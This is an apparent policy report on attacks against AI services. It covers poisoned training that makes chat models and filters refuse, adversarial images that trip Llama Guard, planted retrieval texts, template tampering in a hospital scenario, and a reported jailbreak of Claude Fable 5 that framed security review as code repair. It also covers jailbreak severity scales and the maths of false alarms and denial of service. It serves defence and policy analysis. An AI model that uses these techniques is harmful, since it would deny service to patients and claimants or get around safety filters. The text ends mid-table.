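The researchers then added a trigger, a polite instruction that would look ordinary in a template. The training data now contained 20 examples, some with the trigger and a refusal, others without the trigger and with a normal answer. When the trigger was present, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The paper's introduction attributes the 78% to poisoned training alone, but the attacker also has to get the trigger into the template. The trigger makes the poisoning harder to detect, because someone who tests the model without it will mostly see normal answers.

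These experiments poisoned chat models that refuse requests themselves and did not test separate filters such as Llama Guard. The same method could plausibly work on a filter, since it also learns from labelled examples. An institution that trains its own classifier on generated examples, as Anthropic does, would therefore need to control who can add or edit them. A poisoned filter may also take longer to repair than an altered template. Staff can restore the template's text file in minutes, but they would have to replace a poisoned filter and find the bad examples before training another.

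### Newer tests on images and document collections

Researchers have since caused false refusals without touching anyone's template. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes altering harmless pictures so that filters for images and text would classify them as unsafe. The attacker posts the pictures online and waits for other people to use them. The attack requires the filter's parameters but no access to the service or its users.

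The program makes small changes to a picture until the filter's internal representation of it resembles those of many unsafe images. Each colour value could change by at most 16 steps out of 255. In tests with realistic requests on four filters, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, the altered pictures caused a refusal 76% to 86% of the time. Ordinary image processing weakened the attack only a little. In a test with smaller changes, compressing the pictures reduced the success rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61%.

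Pictures made for one filter fooled the others less than 4% of the time, so an attacker has to know which filter a service uses. The attack also affects only people who use the attacker's pictures. It could affect hospital staff who download an illustration for a patient leaflet, but not those who upload photographs they took themselves.

Shi and colleagues could also choose which violation the filter falsely reported. When they targeted the violent crime category, Llama Guard 3 Vision classified a harmless picture as violent crime in about 80% of attempts. They mention that a service may escalate its enforcement after such refusals, but they did not test whether any service suspends accounts for this reason.

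In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted text in the document collections that chatbots search. Each text repeats a question users are likely to ask, so that the search finds it, then directs the model to a harmful request. This is a prompt injection in the narrower sense. The model follows the instruction far enough to consider the harmful request, then refuses to answer at all.

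With one planted text per question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, refused 95% and 79% of the questions in one set. GPT-4 refused only about 25% in two other sets. In another version of the attack, 785 planted texts in a collection of over five million made GPT-4 refuse 79% of 4,232 questions. Rewording the users' questions, removing duplicate texts and retrieving more passages did not stop the attack. A check for improbable wording tended to separate the planted texts from genuine ones, but Suo and colleagues expect that an attacker could write smoother text.

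False alarms can also overload an institution's security staff. Schulz and Yeung (2025), of the security company HiddenLayer, report in *EchoGram* that short strings made a detector flag harmless prompts, but they give no success rates. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes a different attack that makes filters reason for so long that they use 13 to 63 times as many tokens.

### A hospital chatbot that refuses everyone

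Suppose a hospital uses Llama Guard 3 to filter requests to a staff assistant that receives 5,000 a day. The filter normally blocks 1% of them. Overnight, someone uses a flaw in the client software to add about 40 characters to the end of the prompt template, which is stored in a shared settings file. At 7 a.m., a nurse asks how to dilute an antibiotic and is told that her request breaks the safety policy. She rewords it and gets the same reply, as do a pharmacist and a ward clerk.

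The server appears healthy. Replies arrive faster than usual because the main model never starts an answer, and the software reports no errors. The log lists blocked requests, each with a category of harm, just as it would if the filter were working properly. In one example from Zhang, Xiong and Mao, Llama Guard 3 classified a harmless logic puzzle as child exploitation. A similar entry beside the nurse's name could lead a manager to investigate her instead of the template. A fail-open rule, which lets requests through when the filter breaks down, would not help because the filter is still running.

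The researchers demonstrated a similar failure on AnythingLLM, an open-source framework for building chatbots. Users can edit its templates on a settings page or in local files. A public database listed 46 security flaws in the framework, most involving improper access to files. Once the inserted text was in place, almost every request failed.

### Measurements that would reveal the attack

The hospital could set an alarm for five or more blocked requests in any group of 100. If each request has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, about 0.3% of groups would set off the alarm by chance, or roughly one every six days at this volume. An attack that raised the rate to only 10% would set it off in 98% of groups. Real requests are not fully independent, since people often retry after a refusal, so the hospital would need to adjust the threshold to its own traffic.

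The hospital would also need to count blocked requests separately for each template. If 20 wards had their own templates and sent equal traffic, an attack on one of them would raise the hospital's overall block rate from 1% to about 6%, while that ward's own rate would be close to 100%. An attack on one of 400 equally active users would raise the overall rate to only about 1.2%, too small a rise to notice.

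The count should also distinguish the filter's refusals from the main model's. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that a blocking filter replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so an operator can count the filter's refusals just by searching stored responses for exact matches. The total alone can be very misleading. In one of their tests, two protected systems refused 100 and 91 out of 100 harmful requests, but the filter was responsible for 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second. In the hospital, a sudden rise in the number of fixed messages would point to the filter or the template, while a rise in other refusals would point to the main model or the documents it reads.

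Staff could then find the cause by sending a few harmless test questions in different ways. The table shows the expected results if the hospital has a clean copy of its filter and the attack works on the test questions.

| Cause | Question alone, current filter | Question with template, current filter | Question with template, clean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text inserted in the template | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
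| Poisoned filter | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| Poisoned filter with a trigger in the template | Passes | Blocked | Passes |

No attack works every time, so staff should test with about a dozen questions instead of one. The questions must use the same template as real requests, because a monitoring program that sends them straight to the filter would report that everything was working. Staff should also compare the template with a saved copy, which would reveal the inserted text immediately.

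### Why not break the service more simply?

Anyone who can edit a template could also delete it, fill it with nonsense or shut down the client software. Zhang, Xiong and Mao reply that inserted text is stealthier. After a crash, the hospital's technicians would check the software first. After a refusal, they might wrongly blame the nurse's wording, an overcautious update or the company that supplied the filter, and spend hours investigating each.

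This reply is only partly convincing. A hospital would notice within minutes that its chatbot was refusing nearly everyone, even if the cause stayed hidden. The researchers did not measure how long technicians take to find the inserted text. They advise checking the whole process by hand when many requests fail, and a comparison with a saved template could end the attack quickly. An attacker with this access could also do something worse, such as adding false medical guidance that the chatbot would repeat to staff.

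The attack is more likely to go unnoticed when it blocks only some requests. If the attacker's text blocked half of them, the filter would look erratic, and staff might put up with it for weeks. They might also loosen the filter or switch it off, a risk that Shi and colleagues mention. An attacker who wanted to jailbreak the hospital's chatbot could cause false alarms first and wait for the hospital to remove the filter.

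## A jailbreak report that closed a service: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, from all customers for almost three weeks because of a US government order. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak. No attacker stopped the service, but users lost access as completely as in a successful denial-of-service attack.

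The most detailed account comes from Anthropic, which opposed the order and had a commercial interest in reversing it. Amazon's report is not public, and the Commerce Department, which issued the order, has explained its reasons only briefly.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

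Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

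The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain. CNAS says no government had previously used them to restrict an AI model. The order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A login usually does not reveal the user's citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

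On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which according to Bove included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July. Anthropic said it would restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible, but gave no date.

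### What the researchers asked the model to do

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon paper before the order because Anthropic had asked her to assess it. She says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. As quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Claude model, to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code.

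A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so asking for a repair can reveal much the same information as asking for a security review. Similarly, a benefits chatbot that refuses to write a lasagne recipe might agree to correct one with a missing step. The repair request resembles the disguised requests in GAO's tests, but its stated purpose was a common, legitimate task.

Anthropic's first public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described the results as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, but it still called the whole episode routine defensive work. In a list of uses published after the model returned, however, Anthropic classified exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category it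 expects Fable 5 to block. The one demonstration therefore seems more serious than the other findings, unless attackers could easily have produced it without Fable 5.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 gives the government good reason for concern. The company says the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model underneath, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. An official could not tell from one demonstration of a gap in the safeguards how much else the gap might expose.

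According to CNAS, the administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, and attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials also objected to how Anthropic had released Fable 5. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to powerful models. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak might occur and had not waited for the clearinghouse that could have approved the release.

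The second complaint would apply to every developer. CNAS, which has no stake in Fable 5, says all such models are vulnerable in principle. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April. The US government did not put export controls on that model. This supports Anthropic's argument that withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company.

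Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It tested other models on the same code and found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

If those results are right, the output in Amazon's report was not especially dangerous. But the results don't show what the same technique could have obtained from Fable 5 on harder code. Known and planted flaws are useful for testing whether a model refuses, but a model that finds them may be capable of finding much more. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but an independent test on difficult, unfamiliar software would be better evidence.

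The end of the suspension does not settle who was right either. The government lifted the controls after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with Anthropic, but Anthropic had also changed its safeguards and made new commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Lutnick said on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He did not explain in either statement, as reported, how dangerous the department thought the jailbreak was.

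### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, asked the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, they addressed their open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories that evening, including Moussouris, and the total later passed 100.

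The letter's signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Security teams use these models to find flaws in their own software before someone else does. The signatories said that Anthropic's models were good at this but not uniquely good, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. The order therefore took a tool away from law-abiding companies, while attackers could still use other models.

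There is some tension in this argument, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders should also have been able to switch to them without losing much. The signatories can reply that an honest user gets Fable 5's full ability on permitted work, while an attacker gets only what a jailbreak exposes. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the jailbreak being narrow, which the government doubted.

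Later testing gives some support to the view that Fable 5's safeguards were strong. FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks in July without success, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) put the cost of finding one in Fable 5 by that method above $14,200. But Fable 5 had a new classifier by then. Before the suspension, according to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

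### A wider safety margin

Fable 5 uses safety classifiers trained to recognise cyberattacks, similar to those Anthropic built for chemical weapons. The company deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

To illustrate the margin, suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100. A request to build an attack program scores 90, a request to search a company's software for flaws scores 70, and a request to fix a bug in a login page scores 40. With a cut-off of 65, the classifier blocks the first two. If a jailbreak disguises the requests and lowers each score by 30, the scores become 60, 40 and 10, and all three requests get through.

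With a cut-off of 35, the classifier still blocks the disguised attack program and the disguised search for flaws. The jailbreak now works only for the login page, which was harmless. But the classifier also blocks an honest programmer who asks in plain words for help with that page. According to Anthropic, the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had obtained answers only to requests within the margin, not to the dangerous requests beyond it.

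After the order, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic does not say in its announcement how many attempts the figure is based on or how well the classifier handles variations of the technique, which an attacker who knows about the change would presumably try.

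Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it gives no false-positive rate. Without one, a university can't easily estimate how often Fable 5 would refuse to help a computer science student.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, so the student still gets an answer, though perhaps a less capable one. This reduces the harm from false positives but also limits what the classifier achieves. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found and write the same demonstration, so an attacker whose request is blocked could get much the same answer from Opus 4.8 unless its own safeguards block the request. The classifier is more useful for keeping attackers away from abilities that only Fable 5 has.

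The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says the center's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers meant the old safeguards too, their view is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to restrict the model.

Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and admits that this policy hurts its relations with them. A hospital that is not allowed to let an outside company store patients' questions might be unable to use the model.

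### Scoring a jailbreak

There was no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon finding justified shutting down a service. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale it had been developing with Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Breadth measures how many different tasks or targets the technique works on. Ease of weaponisation covers the effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability covers how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

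The scale is for cyberattacks, but the benefits chatbot can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose one user tricks it into giving an ordinary lasagne recipe, and another obtains a restaurant's unpublished recipe that the office has stored in the system.

| Criterion | Ordinary lasagne recipe | Unpublished restaurant recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because any cookbook has one | High, because it is available nowhere else |
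| Breadth | Not scored | Low, because the trick works for only this recipe |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | High, because one message is enough |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low, because only one person knows the trick |
| Result | CJS-0 | Somewhere above CJS-0 |

If the restaurant published its recipe a year later, the second jailbreak would also fall to CJS-0, although the chatbot's behaviour had not changed. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw before it was known would have been serious, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output would add nothing today.

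Assessors may raise the level set by the total, for example if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it. This should make it harder for a company to play down an inconvenient finding after scoring it, though the company can still give it a low score in the first place.

Anthropic's test results would presumably put the Amazon finding at CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same things. The scale warrants caution because it would support its author's side in a dispute the author had just been in. However, CNAS had independently proposed a similar assessment a few days earlier. Its four criteria are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it lasts through long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can reproduce it. CNAS also treats capabilities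 that are already available as less severe.

The two proposals differ most on who should judge the risk a jailbreak poses. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on several companies' models and assess the risk. This would avoid relying on a developer's assessment of its own product. Anthropic offered to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing.

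Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools also has a drawback. If five companies' models all give away the same harmful information, each company can say its jailbreak adds nothing to what the other four already reveal. Every jailbreak then scores zero, even though fixing all five would make attackers' work harder.

### The industry version

By early November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It also scores capability gain and scope, which measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which measure likelihood. Each score runs from zero to three, and the total gives a rating from low to critical. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar", but Tom's Hardware could not confirm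 that Anthropic had helped write the new version.

The Forum's definitions are more concrete than the general descriptions of the criteria. A jailbreak gets the highest score for scope if it works without redesign across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain may still be harmful, but the Forum says ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then, so it is too early to say whether governments will use it.

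Anthropic also set up a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises it for letting anyone submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and tell other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and does not cover other subjects, such as biological weapons.

These schemes also don't cover most of an institution's own worries. For example, Anthropic says it does not try to stop people from making Claude reveal its system prompt, because it does not consider this a cybersecurity risk. But Mindgard's attack on Doctronic began with such a leak. An institution would have to judge for itself how serious a leak like this is.

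### What customers lost

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, so few institutions can have moved an essential service to it. Anthropic complained that the order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but many of those people probably did not yet depend on it. The same order would have done far more damage if hospitals and banks had been using the model for a year.

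Anthropic's other models all stayed available, and customers could return to Opus 4.8 or use a competitor such as GPT-5.5. There is little public evidence of how individual institutions handled the suspension. One that had kept its previous model running could probably have switched back quickly, while one that had already rewritten and tested its prompts for Fable 5 would have had more work. A backup helps only if the same order doesn't cover it. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so an institution that wanted the latest model could not count on a second American supplier.

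Institutions outside the United States are more exposed to this kind of order. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch". GOV.UK Chat runs on an Anthropic model hosted by Amazon, and nearly all its users are presumably foreign nationals under American law. It opened in March, before Fable 5 existed, and the order did not cover older models. But if a future order did cover its model, checking users' nationality would preserve access for almost none of them.

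American institutions could instead have to check their users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to do this. A hospital may have citizenship records for its staff and could perhaps keep a service open for some of them, but it would have to refuse access to foreign nurses. A benefits office with an anonymous public chatbot would have no such records, so it would have to ask claimants for proof of citizenship or close the chatbot.

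## Why high volume and high stakes increase exposure

Few institutions had time to become dependent on Fable 5, but large public bodies are quickly adopting other AI services. In December 2025, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff can use several companies' models. It passed 1 million users within two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Nine months after the launch, the department counted over 1.7 million users among more than 3 million personnel. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that by 23 September up to 2 million people a week were using the platform.

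User counts can make traffic seem higher than it is. In June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). But CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), citing a post by the department, gives totals of 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts as of May. That is about 44 prompts per user over more than five months, so most users can't have been sending prompts daily. The platform as a whole averaged roughly 350,000 prompts a day.

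GOV.UK Chat is much smaller. In the seven weeks after its soft launch, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, or about 300 a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Its traffic could grow a lot, though. In *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, Trendall (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in May, and that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, up to half of them about questions the chatbot could answer. If 50,000 such questions a day moved to the chatbot, its traffic would be about 160 times as high.

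### A small chance, tried a thousand times

As an illustration, suppose that each attempt to jailbreak a chatbot has a 0.1% chance of success, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. Each attempt has a 99.9% chance of failing. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

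With 100 attempts the chance is about 10%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

A thousand people who each try once have the same combined 63% chance as one person who tries 1,000 times, and a limit on attempts per user would not slow them down. A busy public service can therefore face this problem even if none of its users is especially persistent.

During GOV.UK Chat's pilots, its developers counted 508 jailbreak attempts among about 26,000 questions, or about 2%, according to the Government Digital Service. As a rough guide, the same share of 50,000 questions a day would be nearly 1,000 attempts. The share might well fall as the novelty wears off, since a pilot probably attracts people who want to see what the chatbot will do.

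The guardrails stopped all 508 attempts, but that is too few to rule out a low failure rate. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, there would still be a 60% chance that all 508 would fail. The pilot results are therefore consistent with a chatbot that nobody can jailbreak, but also with one that would be jailbroken about once a day at the higher volume.

Real attempts are not independent, and the 63% figure could be too high or too low. It is too high if some forbidden requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of them have a 0.2% chance per attempt and the other half can never succeed. The average chance is still 0.1%, but someone who picks a request at random and tries it 1,000 times has only a 43% chance of success. If the average stays the same, differences in difficulty always reduce the chance of success over repeated attempts. The Best-of-N experiments showed a similar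 pattern.

But attackers also learn from refusals, as GAO's investigators did. If the chance of success per attempt started at 0.1% and doubled after every 200 attempts, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once. Published methods can raise the chance per attempt further, while bans and retrained classifiers can lower it.

### Fifty false alarms for every attack

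As a second example, suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, about three times GenAI.mil's average up to May, and 100 of them are attacks. Its safety classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of roughly 5,095 flags (1.9%) are real attacks. The classifier correctly passes 99.5% of harmless requests, but there are so many of them that the remaining 0.5% far outnumber the attacks it catches. It also misses five attacks a day.

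If the service blocks every flagged request, it refuses about 5,000 legitimate users a day. If it sends flagged requests to staff instead, and each takes two minutes to read, reviewing them takes about 170 hours a day, or 22 people working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would find one real attack for roughly every 53 false alarms, and people doing repetitive work could easily start to dismiss flags without reading them properly.

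An ordinary test can hide this problem. If half the requests in the test set are attacks, 99.5% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A supplier could truthfully quote that figure to a hospital where 98% of the flags would be wrong. The hospital should ask what share of ordinary requests the classifier flags, and multiply that share by its own traffic to estimate the number of false alarms.

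Even at the same error rate, higher volume makes it harder for staff to deal with each mistake. On a service with 300 requests a day, this classifier would wrongly flag one or two, and one employee could read them and apologise to the users.

The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. At the 2% attack rate seen in the GOV.UK pilots, the million daily requests would include 20,000 attacks. About 80% of the flags would then be correct, but the classifier would miss 1,000 attacks instead of five. Missed attacks therefore replace false alarms as an operator's main problem when attackers are common.

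A much lower false-positive rate helps. At 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's newest published classifiers, the service in the example would have about 500 false alarms a day, and 16% of its flags would be correct. A classifier for the subjects a hospital or benefits office deals with might not do as well.

### One long request every 200 seconds

The third illustration is a queue at a single server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. If requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, the mean wait is

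W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

- W is the average time a request waits before the server starts on it, in seconds.
- λ (lambda) is the average number of requests that arrive each second.
- S is the time the server spends on one request.
- E[S²] is the average of the squares of those times.
- ρ (rho) is the share of the time that the server is busy, which equals λ times the average of S.

Suppose 0.5 requests arrive each second and each takes exactly 1 second. The server is busy half the time, so ρ = 0.5, and E[S²] = 1. The mean wait is 0.5 × 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.5 seconds.

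Now suppose 1% of requests take 40 seconds each. The average time per request rises to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 40 = 1.39 seconds, so ρ rises to 0.695. The average of the squares rises much further, to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,600 = 16.99. The mean wait becomes

W = 0.5 × 16.99 / (2 × 0.305) ≈ 14 seconds

which is about 28 times as long as before.

Most of this increase comes from concentrating the work in a few long requests, and only a small part comes from the extra work itself. If every request took 1.39 seconds, the server would be just as busy, but the mean wait would be only 1.6 seconds. A user who arrives at a random moment is more likely to arrive during any given 40-second request than during any given 1-second one, and also has longer to wait for it to finish. The formula squares the service times because these two effects multiply.

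The attacker in this example sends one request every 200 seconds. A limit of ten requests a minute would allow 33 times as many from a single account. Waiting times also vary widely around the average. The server is idle about 30% of the time, so about 30% of users don't wait, but someone who arrives just after a 40-second request has begun waits at least that long.

The wait rises faster than the share of long requests.

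| Share of requests lasting 40 seconds | Server busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.5 seconds |
| 1% | 69.5% | 14 seconds |
| 2% | 89% | 75 seconds |
| 3% | More work arrives than the server can do | Keeps growing |

Continuous batching changes these numbers considerably. When a server uses it, the formula is a poor guide until the KV cache memory is full. The formula fits better when software handles one request at a time, as in the simulation used in ReasoningBomb.

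Ordinary users' requests may also start to vary more in how much work they require. The Government Digital Service plans for GOV.UK Chat to use "agentic loops" by March 2027, which would let the model take several steps to improve an answer. Some questions would then need many more steps than others. Even without an attacker, this variation would make queues longer than if every request took the average amount of work.

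### When a safety check breaks down

Something goes wrong more often when volume is high, and it does more harm when the stakes are high. High stakes also make it harder to decide what a service should do when one of its checks stops working. The service can fail open, letting requests through without the check, or fail closed, stopping them until the check works again.

Suppose the safety classifier crashes for ten minutes in the illustrated service, which receives 1,000,000 requests a day. About 6,900 requests would normally arrive in that time, and failing closed would reject all of them to stop, on average, 0.7 attacks. That comparison seems to favour failing open.

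Some attacks make safety classifiers reason at such length that they might time out. An attacker who can cause a timeout can send a jailbreak to coincide with it. If the service fails open, meaning it accepts requests the classifier hasn't checked, the jailbreak gets through. If it fails closed, meaning it blocks those requests, the attack denies service to everyone else.

Whether a system should fail open or closed depends on what a wrong answer could do, so one hospital may need different rules for different systems. A chatbot that gives visiting hours can fail open, because an unchecked answer is unlikely to hurt anyone. A system that renews prescriptions should fail closed and pass requests to a physician, since a delay of a few hours is usually safer than the wrong drug. The choice is harder for a tool that tells nurses how to dilute medicines, because an unchecked answer could harm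 a patient, but so could the lack of an answer during an emergency. Failing closed is acceptable here only if nurses can immediately reach another source, such as a pharmacist.

Each check also needs its own rule for whether it should fail open, meaning that requests go through when the check stops working. If a rate limit fails open for ten minutes, the main danger is a flood of requests or a large bill. If a login fails open, strangers may be able to read patients' records, which convenience would hardly ever justify.

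GOV.UK Chat can currently fail closed with relatively little disruption, because people can still read the guidance on the website. Two planned changes would make a breakdown more serious. The output check now finishes before the user sees anything, but the Government Digital Service intends to stream answers as soon as the first part is ready. If the check broke down partway through a streamed answer, failing closed could stop the rest, but the user might already have read the first part. The service also plans to add more agentic abilities over time, and unchecked actions can do more damage than unchecked text.

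### Strangers and deadlines

Unlike a company, which can usually refuse a customer it suspects, a public body often has a duty to serve people whether or not it trusts them. If a benefits office bans a claimant from its chatbot for a suspected jailbreak attempt, she still has a right to her benefits, and staff must help her some other way. With dozens of false alarms for every attack, most of the people banned automatically could be innocent.

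Bans are even weaker when users are anonymous. The US government opened America.gov, a public chatbot for questions about federal services, on 29 September 2026. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reports that it requires no account. A blocked user could presumably return from another device or connection. GOV.UK Chat requires a login, which makes repeated misuse easier to trace but also excludes people who can't or won't use the app.

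America.gov's privacy policy promises not to retain people's messages. This protects users who ask about a sensitive illness or an immigration problem, but it also means staff may be unable to check old conversations to find out how long someone had been using a newly discovered jailbreak. The chatbot currently only helps people find public information. The government hopes to let them enrol in Medicare or apply for a passport through it next year, which would presumably require identifying them.

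Deadlines increase the harm an attacker can do with the same effort. The subjects in highest demand on GOV.UK Chat have been tax, driving and transport, and benefits, all of which involve deadlines. A claimant who gets no answer can usually try again the next day, but not if it is the last evening for reporting a change in her income.

Traffic is also likely to peak just before a deadline, leaving the server with less spare capacity. Suppose total traffic in the single-server queue rises from 0.5 to 0.7 requests a second. Without an attack, the mean wait would be 1.2 seconds. If the attacker still sent one 40-second request every 200 seconds, the mean wait would be about 41 seconds, roughly three times the wait the same attack caused on an ordinary day. People who give up waiting and send their questions again would add to the queue.

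### Many institutions on one provider

An institution can also lose its chatbot when someone attacks the provider. On 8 November 2023, OpenAI confirmed that distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send traffic at once, were causing periodic outages of ChatGPT. SC Magazine also reported partial outages at the company the day before and an API failure earlier on the 8th, but OpenAI attributed only the periodic outages to an attack.

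A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram, citing OpenAI's links with Israel. OpenAI had not named an attacker at that point, and Callie Guenther, a threat researcher at the security company Critical Start, warned that the claim could be a publicity stunt. OpenAI's confirmation, as SC Magazine reported it, did not describe the traffic, so the episode is not evidence that anyone used long answers or needless reasoning against ChatGPT. It does show that an attack could interrupt even the best-known AI service of the time. The interruption also disrupted the work of software developers who relied on OpenAI's API, even though nobody had attacked them.

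Outages have become more common since then, or at least people report them more. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) describes how Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, analyzed 3.72 million user reports. Ookla counted a "major disruption day" whenever US reports about an AI service exceeded ten times its normal daily number. The major AI platforms had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

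| Service | Major disruption days, January to March 2026 |
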